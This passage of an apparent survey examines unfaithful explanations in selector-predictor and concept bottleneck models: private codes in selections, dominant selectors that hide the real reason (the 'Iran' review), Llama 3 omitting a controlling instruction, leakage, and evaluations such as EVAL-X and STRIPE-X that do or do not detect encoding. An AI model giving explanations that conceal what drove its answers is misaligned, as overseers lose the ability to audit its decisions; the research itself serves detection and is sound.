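The comparison somewhat favors REAL-X, because its predictor and the evaluator were trained in the same way. The 11.4% is also less exact than it looks, because an evaluator trained on images with about half their pixels will almost never have been given an image with only one. In a smaller problem with 11 features, the researchers could check EVAL-X against 2,048 separate networks, one for every possible subset of the features. Those networks gave slightly higher scores, but REAL-X still came first. The main finding about L2X does not depend on the evaluator, since 96% accuracy from the content of one pixel is not credible.

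REAL-X's score also fell by seven points under EVAL-X. Its predictor and EVAL-X were trained the same way, so its selector had probably picked pixels that happened to work well with that one predictor.

Jethani and colleagues then tested the methods on 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's own predictor classified 75.0% correctly from ten patches per image, but EVAL-X classified only 54.0% correctly from the same patches. Two radiologists also ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected patches gave enough information for a diagnosis. They could give tied ranks, and the order of the methods varied so that it wouldn't reveal which was which. REAL-X had the best average rank, 1.08, followed by BASE-X with 2.29, INVASE with 2.85 and L2X with 3.57. REAL-X tended to select patches around the edges of the heart, where a radiologist would look.

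The ranking is about as clear as it could be, but it comes from only two people. It measures whether a selection looks useful to an expert, and a selector can pass that test for the wrong reasons. Zheng and colleagues' disguised model, which computes a label first and then picks sensible words to fit it, might well have ranked high too.

### What a mask can give away

For text, Jacovi and Goldberg tried to predict a model's decisions from its mask alone, without the words. Using Lei and colleagues' method on film reviews, they predicted 69.1% of them, against 50% by chance. On news stories with four possible topics, they reached 41.4%, against 25% by chance, but on a task about medical evidence the mask was almost useless.

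They add that this shows only that the predictor could be using the mask, not that it is. The pattern could also arise without a code. If people who liked a film tend to end their reviews with a recommendation, a selector that chooses words only for their meaning will pick later words from positive reviews.

Their results for FRESH help to separate the two explanations. FRESH trains its stages separately, so they cannot develop a shared code. Its masks still predicted 35.4% of the decisions about news topics, well above chance, but only 54.2% of those about film reviews. The gap between 54.2% and 69.1% is therefore better evidence of a code than the gap between 50% and 69.1%, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

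In another test, Jacovi and Goldberg tried to predict the model's decisions using only the rationale's length and its counts of capital letters and punctuation marks. For Lei and colleagues' method on film reviews, these features predicted 57.8% of the decisions, compared with 51.2% when they were taken from the full reviews. Selection had made the features slightly more informative, which is hard to explain if the selector chose words only for their meaning.

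*Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (Holvoet, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes a stronger test. The task was to decide whether a Wikipedia passage supports or refutes a claim. Nobody can do this reliably without knowing the claim, and a network that received only the passage got 56% right. Holvoet jointly trained a selector and a predictor, both based on BERT, and penalized the selector for passing on any part of the claim.

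The resulting predictors never received any text from the claim section of the input, but they were right 80% of the time when the selector gave them 10% of the text and 78% when it gave them 20%. A separate network trained on full texts got only 49% right from the same rationales. In one case the rationale was little more than the words "papua", "guinea" and "indonesia" repeated several times, and the predictor correctly classified the passage as supporting the claim. Unlike the mask-only test, this experiment shows that the predictor used the hidden information, because it could hardly have reached 80% without it.

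The penalty pushed these models toward a code, so this result alone shows only that they can learn one. But Holvoet also trained models without the penalty, and some of them selected only 2% to 4% of the claim. They still got 85% to 86% of the validation cases right, close to the 87% and 88% of the best runs. Other runs selected up to 94% of the claim. The runs differed in their random starting points, so the same program and data could produce either a model with fairly honest explanations or one that relies on a code, and builders might not be able to tell which they had from validation accuracy.

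Holvoet could not work out what the code was. Reading the rationales revealed no pattern, and a standard method for estimating how much each word contributes to an answer required too much computation for texts of this length. An overseer may therefore be able to tell that a model uses a code without being able to read it. The effect was weaker on a harder reading-comprehension task, where models that never passed along the question or the proposed answer got 60% and 64% of the test cases right.

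### How selection creates a pattern that the data lack

Training can turn a full stop into a signal of whether a review is positive, even though the two are unrelated. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the way the selector filters the data.

Suppose there are 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, and all of them contain full stops. Early in training, the selector happens to pass on a full stop from 300 positive reviews and 200 negative ones. Full stops are equally common in both kinds of review, but 60% of those the predictor receives come from positive reviews. The predictor therefore learns to treat a full stop as a weak sign of praise. This rewards the selector for passing on full stops from positive reviews, so it does this more often, and the correlation becomes stronger.

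In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the predictor learns P(Y | Z, g), the probability of label Y given rationale Z and the particular selector g that picked it. Builders assume that it learns P(Y | Z), which does not depend on the selector. Y and Z can be independent in the data and still be correlated once g has selected the rationales. This can happen even in a perfectly clean dataset, so removing misleading patterns beforehand does not prevent it. Liu and colleagues show a favorable beer review from which a jointly trained model selected only a full stop before it predicted "positive", though they say they picked this example because it was so striking.

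They also trained the selector with no reward for accuracy. It learned only to pass on about 10% of each review, so its choices were essentially random. A predictor trained on these fragments still reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, which were about the aroma of beer. To check whether the fragments contained enough opinion to reveal the label, the researchers gave them to a predictor trained on full texts, and it got only about 58% right.

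The predictor did not reach 95% on reviews outside the training data. It had probably memorized accidental features of the fragments, since a selector that picks at random does not encode the answer in its choices. The experiment is good evidence that predictors readily learn from meaningless fragments, which is half of the explanation. It does not show the other half, that the selector then strengthens those patterns until they work on new texts. Holvoet's results are better evidence for that, because those models did well on texts they had not trained on.

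### What the remedies leave open

The remedy in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* is the adversary that predicts the label from the words left out. Training penalizes the selector unless this adversary does worse than the main predictor by a set margin. The aim is to meet the condition

H(Y | Rᶜ) ≥ H(Y | R) + h

H stands for uncertainty about the label Y, R for the rationale, Rᶜ for the rest of the text and h for the margin. A selector that passes on only a full stop fails the condition, because all the praise is still in the rest of the review. With this addition, the introspective model selected a much better rationale from the swamp-water review: "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

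The paper also proves that a selector whose rationales are sufficient, complete and compact is an optimal solution for this training. But the condition only affects what the selector has to include, not how the predictor uses the rationale, which is why Zheng and colleagues could object that a complete rationale may still contain a code.

Liu and colleagues try to change how the predictor reads the rationale. They add a third network, an attacker, which selects words from a review to make the predictor return the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as praise, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review. The predictor learns to answer 50-50 whenever it receives the attacker's selections, so the full stop no longer works as a signal. After this training, the attacker succeeded only about half the time. The rationales also matched human annotations better. For the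 appearance of beer, with about 10% of the text selected, a combined score for precision and completeness rose from 48.8 to 57.8.

Mixed reviews are a problem for this method. The attacker could pass on "The plot makes no sense" from a positive film review, and the predictor would learn to treat a real complaint as noise. Liu and colleagues reply that genuine praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. They show that, if so, the predictor will still recognize praise with at least 75% confidence. Mixed reviews also mean that the attacker's high success rate against ordinary joint models does not clearly prove that those models used codes, because some of the attacks may have worked through real opinions. The proof that an attacker can always find a meaningless pattern assumes that the attacker can make any selection.

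Holvoet instead penalized the predictor and selector when their answer differed from an independent network's answer for the same rationale. The average gap in accuracy between the predictor and the independent network fell from 21 to 8 percentage points with 10% of the text selected, and from 11 to 3 points with 20%. However, the independent network had trained on full texts, so its answers about fragments may be unreliable. Zheng and colleagues raised the same objection to Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal.

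*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) presents a method meant to hide from the predictor which features were selected. Most selector models replace unselected features with zeros, which makes the pattern of selections easy to detect. In the paper's example, a model uses the temperature to predict whether a shop will sell ice cream. If the selector blanks out the temperature on every warm day, the blank comes to mean "warm". The method instead fills the gap with a temperature drawn at random from the data, so the predictor cannot easily tell whether the value is real. The selector and predictor can therefore be trained jointly.

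If the random values fitted perfectly with the selected ones, the predictor could not detect the mask. But such values are hard to generate, so the model draws each feature separately. This can produce odd combinations, such as a winter date with a summer temperature, which a predictor could in principle learn to recognize. Ellinson and colleagues found no sign of this in their experiments, even when the features were highly correlated. Their method also mixes each real value with a random one instead of keeping or removing it completely. Unless the real value's share is exactly zero, a little information about a supposedly unselected feature can still reach the predictor, which weakens the guarantee of exclusion.

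REAL-X avoids private codes more directly, because its predictor never learns from the selector's choices. But the predictor has to work with any subset of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Ellinson and colleagues still list REAL-X as free of private codes, in the sense that its predictor cannot exploit the pattern of blanks.

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions*, use a stricter standard, and REAL-X fails it. They require that a selection reveal nothing about the label or the unselected features beyond what the selected features themselves reveal. To test this, they created a problem with ten yes-or-no features and calculated the lowest error that any selector could achieve under this rule. REAL-X, L2X and INVASE all had lower errors with the same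 number of features, which is possible only if their choice of features carries extra information.

This can happen even if the predictor infers nothing from the choice of what it is shown. Suppose a model predicts the number of heads in two coin tosses. Such a predictor guesses 1.5 if it is shown one head, 0.5 if it is shown one tail, and 1 if it is shown nothing. If a selector always shows the first coin, the guess is always wrong by half a head. But a selector with access to both coins can show one of them when they match and neither when they differ. The guess is then wrong by half a head when the coins match and right when they differ. The predictor is shown fewer coins on average but makes smaller errors, because the selector used the hidden coin to decide what to show.

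Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector meets their standard only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the selected features. Their own method, sequential unmasking without reversion, achieves this by revealing the input in steps. The selector picks the first feature without seeing any of the input. The value of that feature then determines whether the selector stops or which feature it reveals next. It cannot take a feature back. On small images of clothing, the method recognized a pair of trousers from two patches of nine pixels each, and it was more accurate than REAL-X for the same number of patches.

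This method avoids the first premise of the relocation argument, that the selector processes everything it withholds. However, the selector's first choice cannot depend on the input. The researchers show that if a selector may pick only one feature, and the features can occur in any combination, no method that meets their standard can adapt that choice to the input. Revealing a long text would also take many steps. For the film review, the selector might always begin with the last word, "again", and then reveal the words before it. People might still not understand why it chose a particular word next, but every word that influenced its choice would be in the rationale.

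## Meaningful explanations chosen for reasons that are not shown

A selector can choose relevant, readable words because of something it leaves out. Jacovi and Goldberg call a selector dominant if it determines the answer from one part of the input, then passes on a different part from which the predictor will reach the same answer. Readers can see that something is wrong when the reason given for a favorable review is a full stop, but relevant, readable words would not make them suspicious.

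An invented film review reads, "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The reviewer liked the film, but the model labels the review negative. In the model's data, "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review than "disappointed", partly because people also write "not disappointed". If the film had been about Hawaii, the model would have labeled the review positive. But the selector was trained to choose the kinds of words that human annotators mark as reasons, and annotators avoid giving a country's name as a reason to dislike a film. So the selector chooses "negative" because of "Iran" but passes on "disappointed" as the explanation.

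"Disappointed" would normally be weak evidence of a negative review. But the selector includes the word only when it has already classified the review as negative, so the predictor learns to rely on it. In the rationales the predictor receives, "disappointed" is as good a sign of a negative review as "Iran" is in the full text.

A developer who read this rationale would probably conclude that the model had misunderstood a mild complaint. The obvious fix would be to add training examples containing "not disappointed", but the model might still mark down films about Iran afterward. A filmmaker who suspected that the model had penalized the film's subject would find no evidence of this in the rationale.

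The review is fictional, so it shows only that a dominant selector is possible. Such a selector resembles the disguised model of Zheng and colleagues, which picked sensible words to fit a label it had already computed, but it needs no prepared word list. Training on human rationales, which developers use to make explanations look more reasonable, is enough to create an incentive for the selector to leave out "Iran".

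### Features that decide which other features matter

In medicine, a selector could omit something important even when no controversial word is involved. Jethani and colleagues describe a model that predicts which patients with chest pain will die. One of its inputs is a blood test for troponin, which indicates heart injury. If the result is abnormal, images of the heart help show how serious the disease is. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest x-ray may be more useful. Troponin is therefore a control-flow feature, an input that determines which other inputs matter.

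A selector might pass on only the heart images for one patient and only the chest x-ray for another. Both are relevant, so neither would seem odd to a doctor. But the doctor would not learn why the heart images mattered for the first patient, and might conclude that the blood test had played no part. If the laboratory had mixed up two blood samples, the rationale would give the doctor no reason to check them.

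Jethani and colleagues proved that joint training favors this kind of omission. Their Lemma 2 assumes that a decision tree generates the labels. Control-flow features determine which branch applies, and at the end of each branch a different set of features determines the probability of each label. As in Lemma 1, every extra feature increases a penalty.

The troponin example illustrates the proof. Suppose one selector passes on the troponin result and the relevant image, while a rival passes on only the image. The predictor does equally well with both, because the rival passes on heart images only when troponin is abnormal, so the predictor can infer the abnormal result from seeing them. Including the troponin result would add to the penalty without improving the prediction, so the rival gets the higher score.

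The lemma compares the omission with a selection of all the relevant features. A shorter code might score even higher, and real training may not find the best solution.

Ellinson and colleagues extend the result to a wider class of inputs, which they call switch features. A switch feature matters only through the range it falls in, like the temperature in their ice cream example, where a blank came to mean "warm". They prove that a selector can omit such a feature at least as often as its most common range occurs, without losing accuracy. If half of all days are warm, the selector can omit the temperature at least half the time.

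### How often selectors leave the feature out

Jethani and colleagues tested this on artificial data with eleven random features and a yes-or-no label. Ten of the features formed three groups, and in each dataset the sign of the eleventh feature determined which of two groups set the probability of the label. The eleventh feature mattered for every input, so a complete explanation would always include it. The table gives the percentage of inputs for which each method selected it.

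| Method | Features 1–2 or 3–6 | Features 1–2 or 7–10 | Features 3–6 or 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X (joint training) | 24.3% | 31.2% | 61.5% |
| INVASE (joint training) | 41.1% | 47.2% | 37.6% |
| BASE-X (joint training) | 35.0% | 24.5% | 27.2% |
| REAL-X (separate predictor) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under Lemma 2, the rate for the joint methods would be zero. Jethani and colleagues attribute the difference to incomplete training in INVASE. L2X selects a fixed number of features, so when that number is large enough, it can include the eleventh feature without penalty.

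No one would have detected the problem from accuracy alone. On the first dataset, INVASE got 71.3% of the labels right with its own predictor, slightly more than REAL-X with 70.1%. The order reversed when the independent evaluator EVAL-X made predictions from the same selections, with 66.8% for INVASE and 68.6% for REAL-X. But 10.7% of the features REAL-X selected on that dataset were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

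Ellinson and colleagues repeated the test over 20 runs per dataset. The eleventh feature determines which other features are relevant. INVASE selected it about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%, while REAL-X and their own method typically reached 100%. INVASE's rate is close to what their theorem suggests, since the feature was negative half the time. When they added the missing eleventh feature to INVASE's selections by hand, the selections contained at least 99.8% of the relevant features, so INVASE had already found nearly all the others.

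Oosterhuis and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their step-by-step method. The method selected the eleventh feature every time and learned to reveal it first. This makes sense because the method needs that feature to determine which of the others to reveal next.

### Encoding as conditional dependence

In both the case of the omitted troponin result and that of the full stop that stands for praise, the choice of what to show carries information that the shown content lacks. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) turns this into a definition that covers both cases.

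Let x be the input and y the label. Let v be a set of positions in the input, such as "the ninth word", and let x_v = a mean that the input has the values a in those positions. Finally, let E_v be 1 if the selector chose exactly the positions v for this input, and 0 if it chose anything else. The explanation is encoding if, for some explanations that actually occur,

P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

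The right-hand side is the probability of the label given only that the input contains these values. The left-hand side is the probability given also that the selector selected them to be shown. If the two differ, the label depends on the selection even after the values are known, which statisticians call conditional dependence.

The difference is easy to calculate in an example with three bits, a, b and c, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label equals a 90% of the time when c is 1, and equals b 90% of the time when c is 0. The selector passes on a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but it never passes on c.

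Suppose someone learns only that a is 1. There is a 50% chance that c is 1, in which case the label is 1 with probability 0.9. Otherwise the label follows b, which could equally well be 0 or 1, so the probability is 0.5. Together this gives

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

If the person also learns that the selector chose to show a, then c must be 1, and the probability rises from 0.7 to 0.9. This increase comes entirely from c, which the person never sees.

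However, the best guess is the same in both cases. Someone who ignores the selector's choice will still guess that the label is 1 and will be right just as often, but with too little confidence. A test that counts correct answers therefore cannot detect this kind of encoding. Puli and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation, where several encoding explanations were as accurate under EVAL-X as the best possible explanation. The single-pixel code for digits was easier to detect because EVAL-X could not guess the digits from those pixels.

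The definition also covers cases like the review about Iran. In one of Puli and colleagues' examples, a reviewer had a terrible day and saw a film that was "not great". The selector uses "not great" to choose a negative label but gives "terrible" as the explanation, because that word is more often a sign of a bad review. Here "terrible" describes the day, and someone who had a terrible day might still have enjoyed the film, so the selector's choice of the word provides more information about the label than the word itself does.

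Unlike Jacovi and Goldberg's notion of a Trojan explanation, this definition depends only on probabilities, not on what readers expect. Researchers can therefore try to measure encoding without knowing the code or how the selector works.

### What an explanation without encoding has to show

To avoid encoding in the three-bit example, the selector could pass on a and c when c is 1, and b and c when c is 0. A reader who sees that a and c are both 1 can work out the probability of 0.9 from those values, and knowing that the selector chose them doesn't change that probability.

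Puli and colleagues conclude that a non-encoding explanation contains every informative input that went into producing it, a property they call "what you see is what you get". They reason that if an omitted input affected the choice of explanation and was informative about the label, the choice would carry some of that information, so the explanation would be encoding. An omitted input may still affect the choice if it is unrelated to the label. For instance, a selector could use a pure-noise feature to choose between two equally good pieces of evidence.

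They illustrate what a reader would otherwise miss with a version of the example in which the label always equals the relevant bit. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0. When c changes from 0 to 1, the encoding explanation changes from "b is 0" to "a is 1", and the label changes from 0 to 1. Neither a nor b has changed, so a reader who compares the two explanations cannot work out why the label changed.

Taken literally, the conclusion about every informative input is slightly too strong. A loan model's selector might pass on an applicant's income if the neighborhood is very rich or very poor, and the applicant's savings if it is average. If the good and bad risks balance out exactly, the choice of income does not help predict repayment. The explanation then counts as non-encoding, although the neighborhood helps predict repayment and determined what the selector passed on. Such a balance would be rare.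 The stricter standard of Oosterhuis and colleagues rules out this explanation because the choice of income reveals something about the neighborhood, but it also forbids the harmless use of noise.

Even so, this is probably the strongest formal reply to the argument that coupled models only move the opacity to an earlier step. If an explanation is non-encoding, a reader who knows its values learns nothing more about the label from knowing that the selector chose them. This holds even if nobody understands the selector's network.

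The reply concerns information about the label, though, not why the selector works as it does. A selector that always passes on the first word of a review is non-encoding, because a choice that never varies carries no information, but its explanations are useless. A selector that always passes on the whole review is also non-encoding, but it moves the opacity to the predictor. The content of a useful explanation must also predict the label well.

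Whether a selector is encoding also depends on the population of inputs. A selector may be non-encoding for one hospital's patients but encoding for another's, where troponin and the other tests are related differently. To predict what it will select for unfamiliar patients, people would need to know more about how it works.

The definition can apply to explanations of the data or of a model, depending on whether y is the true outcome or the model's answer. Puli and colleagues point out that researchers often confuse the two. Someone who wants to know why a bank's model refused a loan needs a test that uses the model's answers.

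### Which evaluations detect encoding

Puli and colleagues use the definition to compare four ways of scoring explanations. They call an evaluation a weak detector if no encoding explanation can get the best possible score, and a strong detector if every non-encoding explanation scores higher than every encoding one.

ROAR, an earlier evaluation, blanks out the selected features and trains a new model on the rest. If the new model predicts badly, the selected features are counted as important. Puli and colleagues also analyze a related evaluation, which they call FRESH after the method described earlier. It deletes the selected features altogether. Both evaluations fail in the three-bit example. When c is 1 and the evaluation removes a, the remaining bits don't help predict the label, because b is irrelevant and c alone gives no information about the label. The explanation therefore gets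 the best possible score even though it never shows c.

EVAL-X scores an explanation by the average logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gives to the true label. A perfect score is zero, and always guessing 50-50 scores −0.69. In the three-bit example, the encoding explanation scores −0.44, while the best explanation, which includes c, scores about −0.33. Puli and colleagues prove that no encoding explanation can reach the best score, so EVAL-X is a weak detector. It isn't a strong detector, because a non-encoding explanation that always shows only c scores −0.69, which is lower than the encoding explanation's score.

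Their own evaluation, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × I(E_v ; y | x_v), averaged over the explanations

The term I measures how much the selector's choice reduces uncertainty about the label once the values are known. It is zero exactly when the explanation is non-encoding. The penalty has weight α, which the researchers set to 20. In the three-bit example, the choice carries about 0.10 units of information, which lowers the score from −0.44 to about −2.5. A non-encoding explanation can never score below a prediction based only on how common each label is, which scores −0.69 for two equally common labels. A score below that baseline is therefore a sign of encoding.

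Another test of the evaluations used pictures assembled from colored patches and photographs of cats and dogs. The color determined whether the label came from the upper or the lower photograph.

| What the explanation shows | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The color and the photograph that set the label | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower photograph | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
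| Only the photograph that set the label (encoding) | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

Only STRIPE-X ranks the encoding explanation last. ROAR scores it as highly as the complete explanation, and EVAL-X scores it above a less informative explanation that involves no encoding.

STRIPE-X's terms are estimates from trained models, and a high α magnifies any error, so an honest explanation can fail. The proof that STRIPE-X is a strong detector requires an α large enough for the explanation being tested, so at a fixed α of 20, a choice that reveals very little can still score above the threshold. A low score shows that something is missing, but people still have to find out what.

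### Why short explanations bring the problem back

When REAL-X could choose how many features to select, it always included the control-flow feature. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one feature in their simulations, its selections matched the encoding pattern for at least 80% of inputs. In the test with cats and dogs, where it could select only one patch, it showed the relevant photograph and left out the color for every picture.

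In the three-bit example, an explanation may show only one bit, and honest explanations score poorly on EVAL-X. Always showing c scores −0.69, and always showing a scores about −0.61. Showing a or b according to the hidden value of c scores −0.44, the highest score possible for a one-bit explanation. A method that maximizes this score will therefore encode c in its choice of bit, even if its predictor has never adapted to its selector.

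People often want short explanations because they are easier to read. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, trained language models to explain their answers with a single word. This makes it easy to test whether the word affects the answer, but one word can't give both a piece of evidence and the reason it was relevant.

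Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar point with a mixed review of a book holder. They imagine two models that both classify the review as positive. In one, the selector passes on only the word "nice", and in the other it passes on a fuller selection that works as a summary. If a customer claims that the product's sturdiness did not affect the decision, there is no way to check this from the single word. The summary seems safer, but they stress that it guarantees nothing either, because its selector may also have determined the answer before choosing the text.

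### A language model that leaves out the instruction

Puli and colleagues also looked for encoding in explanations from Llama 3, a large language model. They generated 10,000 short reviews that gave one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film. Each review ended with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The ending was a control-flow feature because it determined which adjective described the film.

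The model had to give the sentiment toward the film and the words behind its answer. When a review called the day "resplendent" and the film "hollow" and ended with "that is it", the model gave "hollow" as its explanation. When the ending was instead an instruction to reverse the adjectives, it gave "resplendent". The model had clearly used the ending, but in more than 70% of cases it selected the adjective that described the film and left out the ending that determined which adjective applied.

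For the five most common kinds of selection, which covered 8,136 reviews, the STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69. EVAL-X alone gave −0.50, which would have looked acceptable.

The prompt partly explains this. Puli and colleagues told the model to include all the words it had looked at, as a safeguard against encoding, but also to use as few words as possible. A model trying to follow both instructions might well drop the ending. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often the model would omit the ending if it weren't told to be brief.

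The test also did not involve a coupled model, in which a separate predictor works only from the selected words. Llama 3 had access to the whole review and stated the sentiment before the explanation. The result shows that a language model can select relevant words and omit what made them relevant, even without joint training to encourage it. Making such selections a predictor's only input would not restore the missing sentence.

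Newer and larger models may do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own answer would change. The edits worked 12 percentage points more often with each doubling in model size. This is encouraging, but an edit can work without showing why the edited word mattered. Replacing "hollow" with "brilliant" would change the answer about the film without mentioning the sentence that made "hollow" relevant.

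### Answering first and selecting afterwards

Jacovi and Goldberg avoid the dominant selector by using the reversed order described earlier, which they call predict-select-verify. The predictor first answers from the full text, ŷ = m_p(x), and the mask h must then select text that gives the same answer, m_p(h ⊙ x) = ŷ. The model also loses no accuracy, because the predictor answers from the full text.

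The rationale for the Iran review might still be "disappointed". Verification succeeds if the predictor labels the full review negative because of "Iran" and also returns "negative" when it receives only "disappointed". The rationale still omits "Iran", but "disappointed" is now described accurately, as evidence that supports a decision already made rather than as the whole basis for it.

Many different selections can pass such a check, so Jacovi and Goldberg add a procedure for asking a more specific question. The user names the label they expected and marks the words that support it. If the predictor returns a different label from those words alone, the model does not use them as evidence for the expected label. If it returns the expected label, a search finds the smallest addition to those words that restores the original label.

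They demonstrate an automatic version on a news story about faulty Siemens phones, which the model had classified as science and technology instead of business. The predictor gave the right answer when given the body of the article without its headline. Adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline made it wrong again. In the same way, someone who suspected a bias in the film model could start with "Interesting movie" and test whether adding "Iran" turned the answer negative, even if the selector had not chosen that word.

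Zheng and colleagues' objection that the predictor may respond arbitrarily to text with words blanked out applies to every step of this procedure. The check assumes that the predictor's answer to "disappointed" surrounded by blanks indicates how it treats the word in a normal sentence. If the answer is arbitrary, the check can pass or fail for irrelevant reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg cite earlier work in which researchers kept removing words from a text and found that surprisingly few were enough to produce the same answer. They count that as successful debugging, but it also suggests that passing the check may not mean much. Their remedy of training on randomly blanked texts should help, but like REAL-X, it has difficulty with the huge number of possible selections.

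Zheng and colleagues want the explanation to come before the decision, so even a reliable check would not satisfy them. Their ideal selector gathers the evidence for every label without favoring any, and leaves the decision to the predictor. But they concede that people would again have to understand the selector to verify that it does this.

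## Named concepts predicted by an unexplained extractor

A concept extractor outputs values for the same list of concepts for every input. The x-ray model of Koh and colleagues always gives the same ten ratings, so it can't encode the arthritis grade in which ratings it shows, as a selector can in which words it selects. The concept names also make the explanation easier to check, because a radiologist knows what a bone spur looks like. But the ratings still come from a neural network that nobody can interpret.

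The extractor's number for "bone spurs" may contain information about something other than bone spurs, which the predictor then uses. This fault, called leakage, makes it unclear what the predictor relied on. Or the extractor may get the right number from the wrong evidence, such as general wear of the joint, because worn joints usually have spurs. It is then unclear whether the extractor will be right about an unusual patient. A model can have either fault without the other.

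### The right value from the wrong part of the picture

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) traced concept predictions back to the image using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a prediction. They tested two models, one trained jointly and one independently, on the photographs of 200 bird species that Koh and colleagues had also used, and chose photographs for which both models had got the concept right. For "wing pattern", both models' maps highlighted the whole bird. For "leg color", they tried three ways of drawing the maps, and none highlighted the leg.

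The evidence is a few example pictures, and Margeloiu and colleagues add that saliency methods may be badly suited to concept models. Still, it is striking that independent training made no visible difference, since it trains the extractor without using the answer.

The dataset may be partly responsible. Every training photograph of a species has the same concept values, so if the goldfinch has black wings in the dataset, the label is "black wings" even when the wings are hidden. An extractor can do well by recognizing the species from the whole bird and reporting the matching wing color, from which the predictor then infers the species. The answer would then be determined before the explanation, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned, and this could happen even if the extractor was never trained on species labels. The maps are consistent with this account but don't prove it.

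In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested the same suspicion by changing the images. They define a concept's local region as the smallest part of the input that determines the concept. An extractor respects locality if changes outside that region don't change its prediction of the concept.

In one test they blacked out either the part of the bird that a concept refers to or some other part. On a scale from 0 to 1, hiding the relevant part changed the concept's predicted value by 0.113 on average, and hiding an irrelevant part changed it by 0.107. In one example, the prediction for "tail color" stayed the same after they covered the tail, and they conclude that the model infers the color from the head and body. On photographs of everyday scenes, where the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons, the gap was wider, with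 a change of 0.144 for the relevant part and 0.095 for an irrelevant one.

In another test, Raman and colleagues used simple artificial pictures with a triangle or a square in each position. The shapes were independent of each other, so pixels outside a shape's position were no help in identifying it. An extractor with seven layers identified every shape correctly, yet the researchers could move its predicted value for a shape all the way from 0 to 1 by altering only those outside pixels. The predictions of shallower extractors changed less, but even for the best of them the average change was 0.4.

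This second result is less serious than it sounds, because the altered pixels need not resemble anything the model would meet in use. When the researchers compared only actual pictures from the artificial dataset, and had trained the extractor on at least half the possible combinations of shapes, the largest changes averaged about 0.06. The masking test on birds is better evidence of a practical problem, and its results agree with the saliency maps.

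Raman and colleagues also prove that if concepts are strongly correlated, an extractor can predict one of them with little error from the others alone. Ordinary accuracy tests can't detect this because test pictures usually contain the same correlations as the training pictures. A bird with an ordinary head and an unusual tail would reveal it, but such birds are rare in the data. Training on more varied combinations of concepts helped on all three datasets.

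### Two formulas for leakage

Leakage concerns what the predictor can learn from a reported value, whatever part of the picture the value came from. Researchers measure it with mutual information, written I(A;B), which is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the value that the extractor reports, and Y the correct answer. One definition says that a concept leaks if

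I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y)

In words, the reported value reveals more about the answer than the true value would. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turn this difference into a score for each concept, and use a second score for values that reveal too much about other concepts on the list.

The other definition uses the whole list of concepts at once. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure leakage as

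I(y;ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here c stands for all the true concept values, ĉ for all the reported ones, and H for uncertainty. The formula measures how much the reported values would still reveal about the answer to someone who already knew all the true ones. It has the same form as the penalty Puli and colleagues use to detect encoding in selected words.

The two definitions can give different results. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatments from biopsy images, using concepts such as the tumor's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the model's concepts. Suppose that high and low grades are equally common, that half of all tumors have spread regardless of grade, and that each of the four combinations calls for a different treatment. The true grade then provides one bit of information about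 the treatment. If the extractor's "grade" actually tracked whether the cancer had spread, it would also provide one bit. Leakage would be zero under the first definition, because the two amounts are equal, but one bit under the second, because the reported value reveals whether the cancer has spread, which the true grade doesn't.

Conversely, if the value for one concept also contains information about another concept on the list, the first definition may count this as leakage, but the second won't, because someone who knows all the true values learns nothing new from it. A clinician who changes that value would still alter more than its name suggests.

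### Predicting odd and even from "is a 4" and "is a 5"

Margeloiu and colleagues reduced the list of concepts for the knee x-rays to one to show how much information a jointly trained extractor can leak. A predictor given the true value of one concept had a typical error in the arthritis grade of between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models with the same single concept had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they had with all ten concepts. The single predicted value must therefore have contained much more information than the concept it was named after.

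Separately trained models had errors close to those obtained with the true concept values, which suggested that separate training would prevent leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found a case in which it doesn't. The task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and the explanation consisted of two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images. The true value of both concepts was therefore "no" for every image, and a predictor given those values could only guess, with 50% accuracy.

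They trained the extractor first, on the two concepts alone, and then trained a predictor on its output. The predictor got 69% of the digits right.

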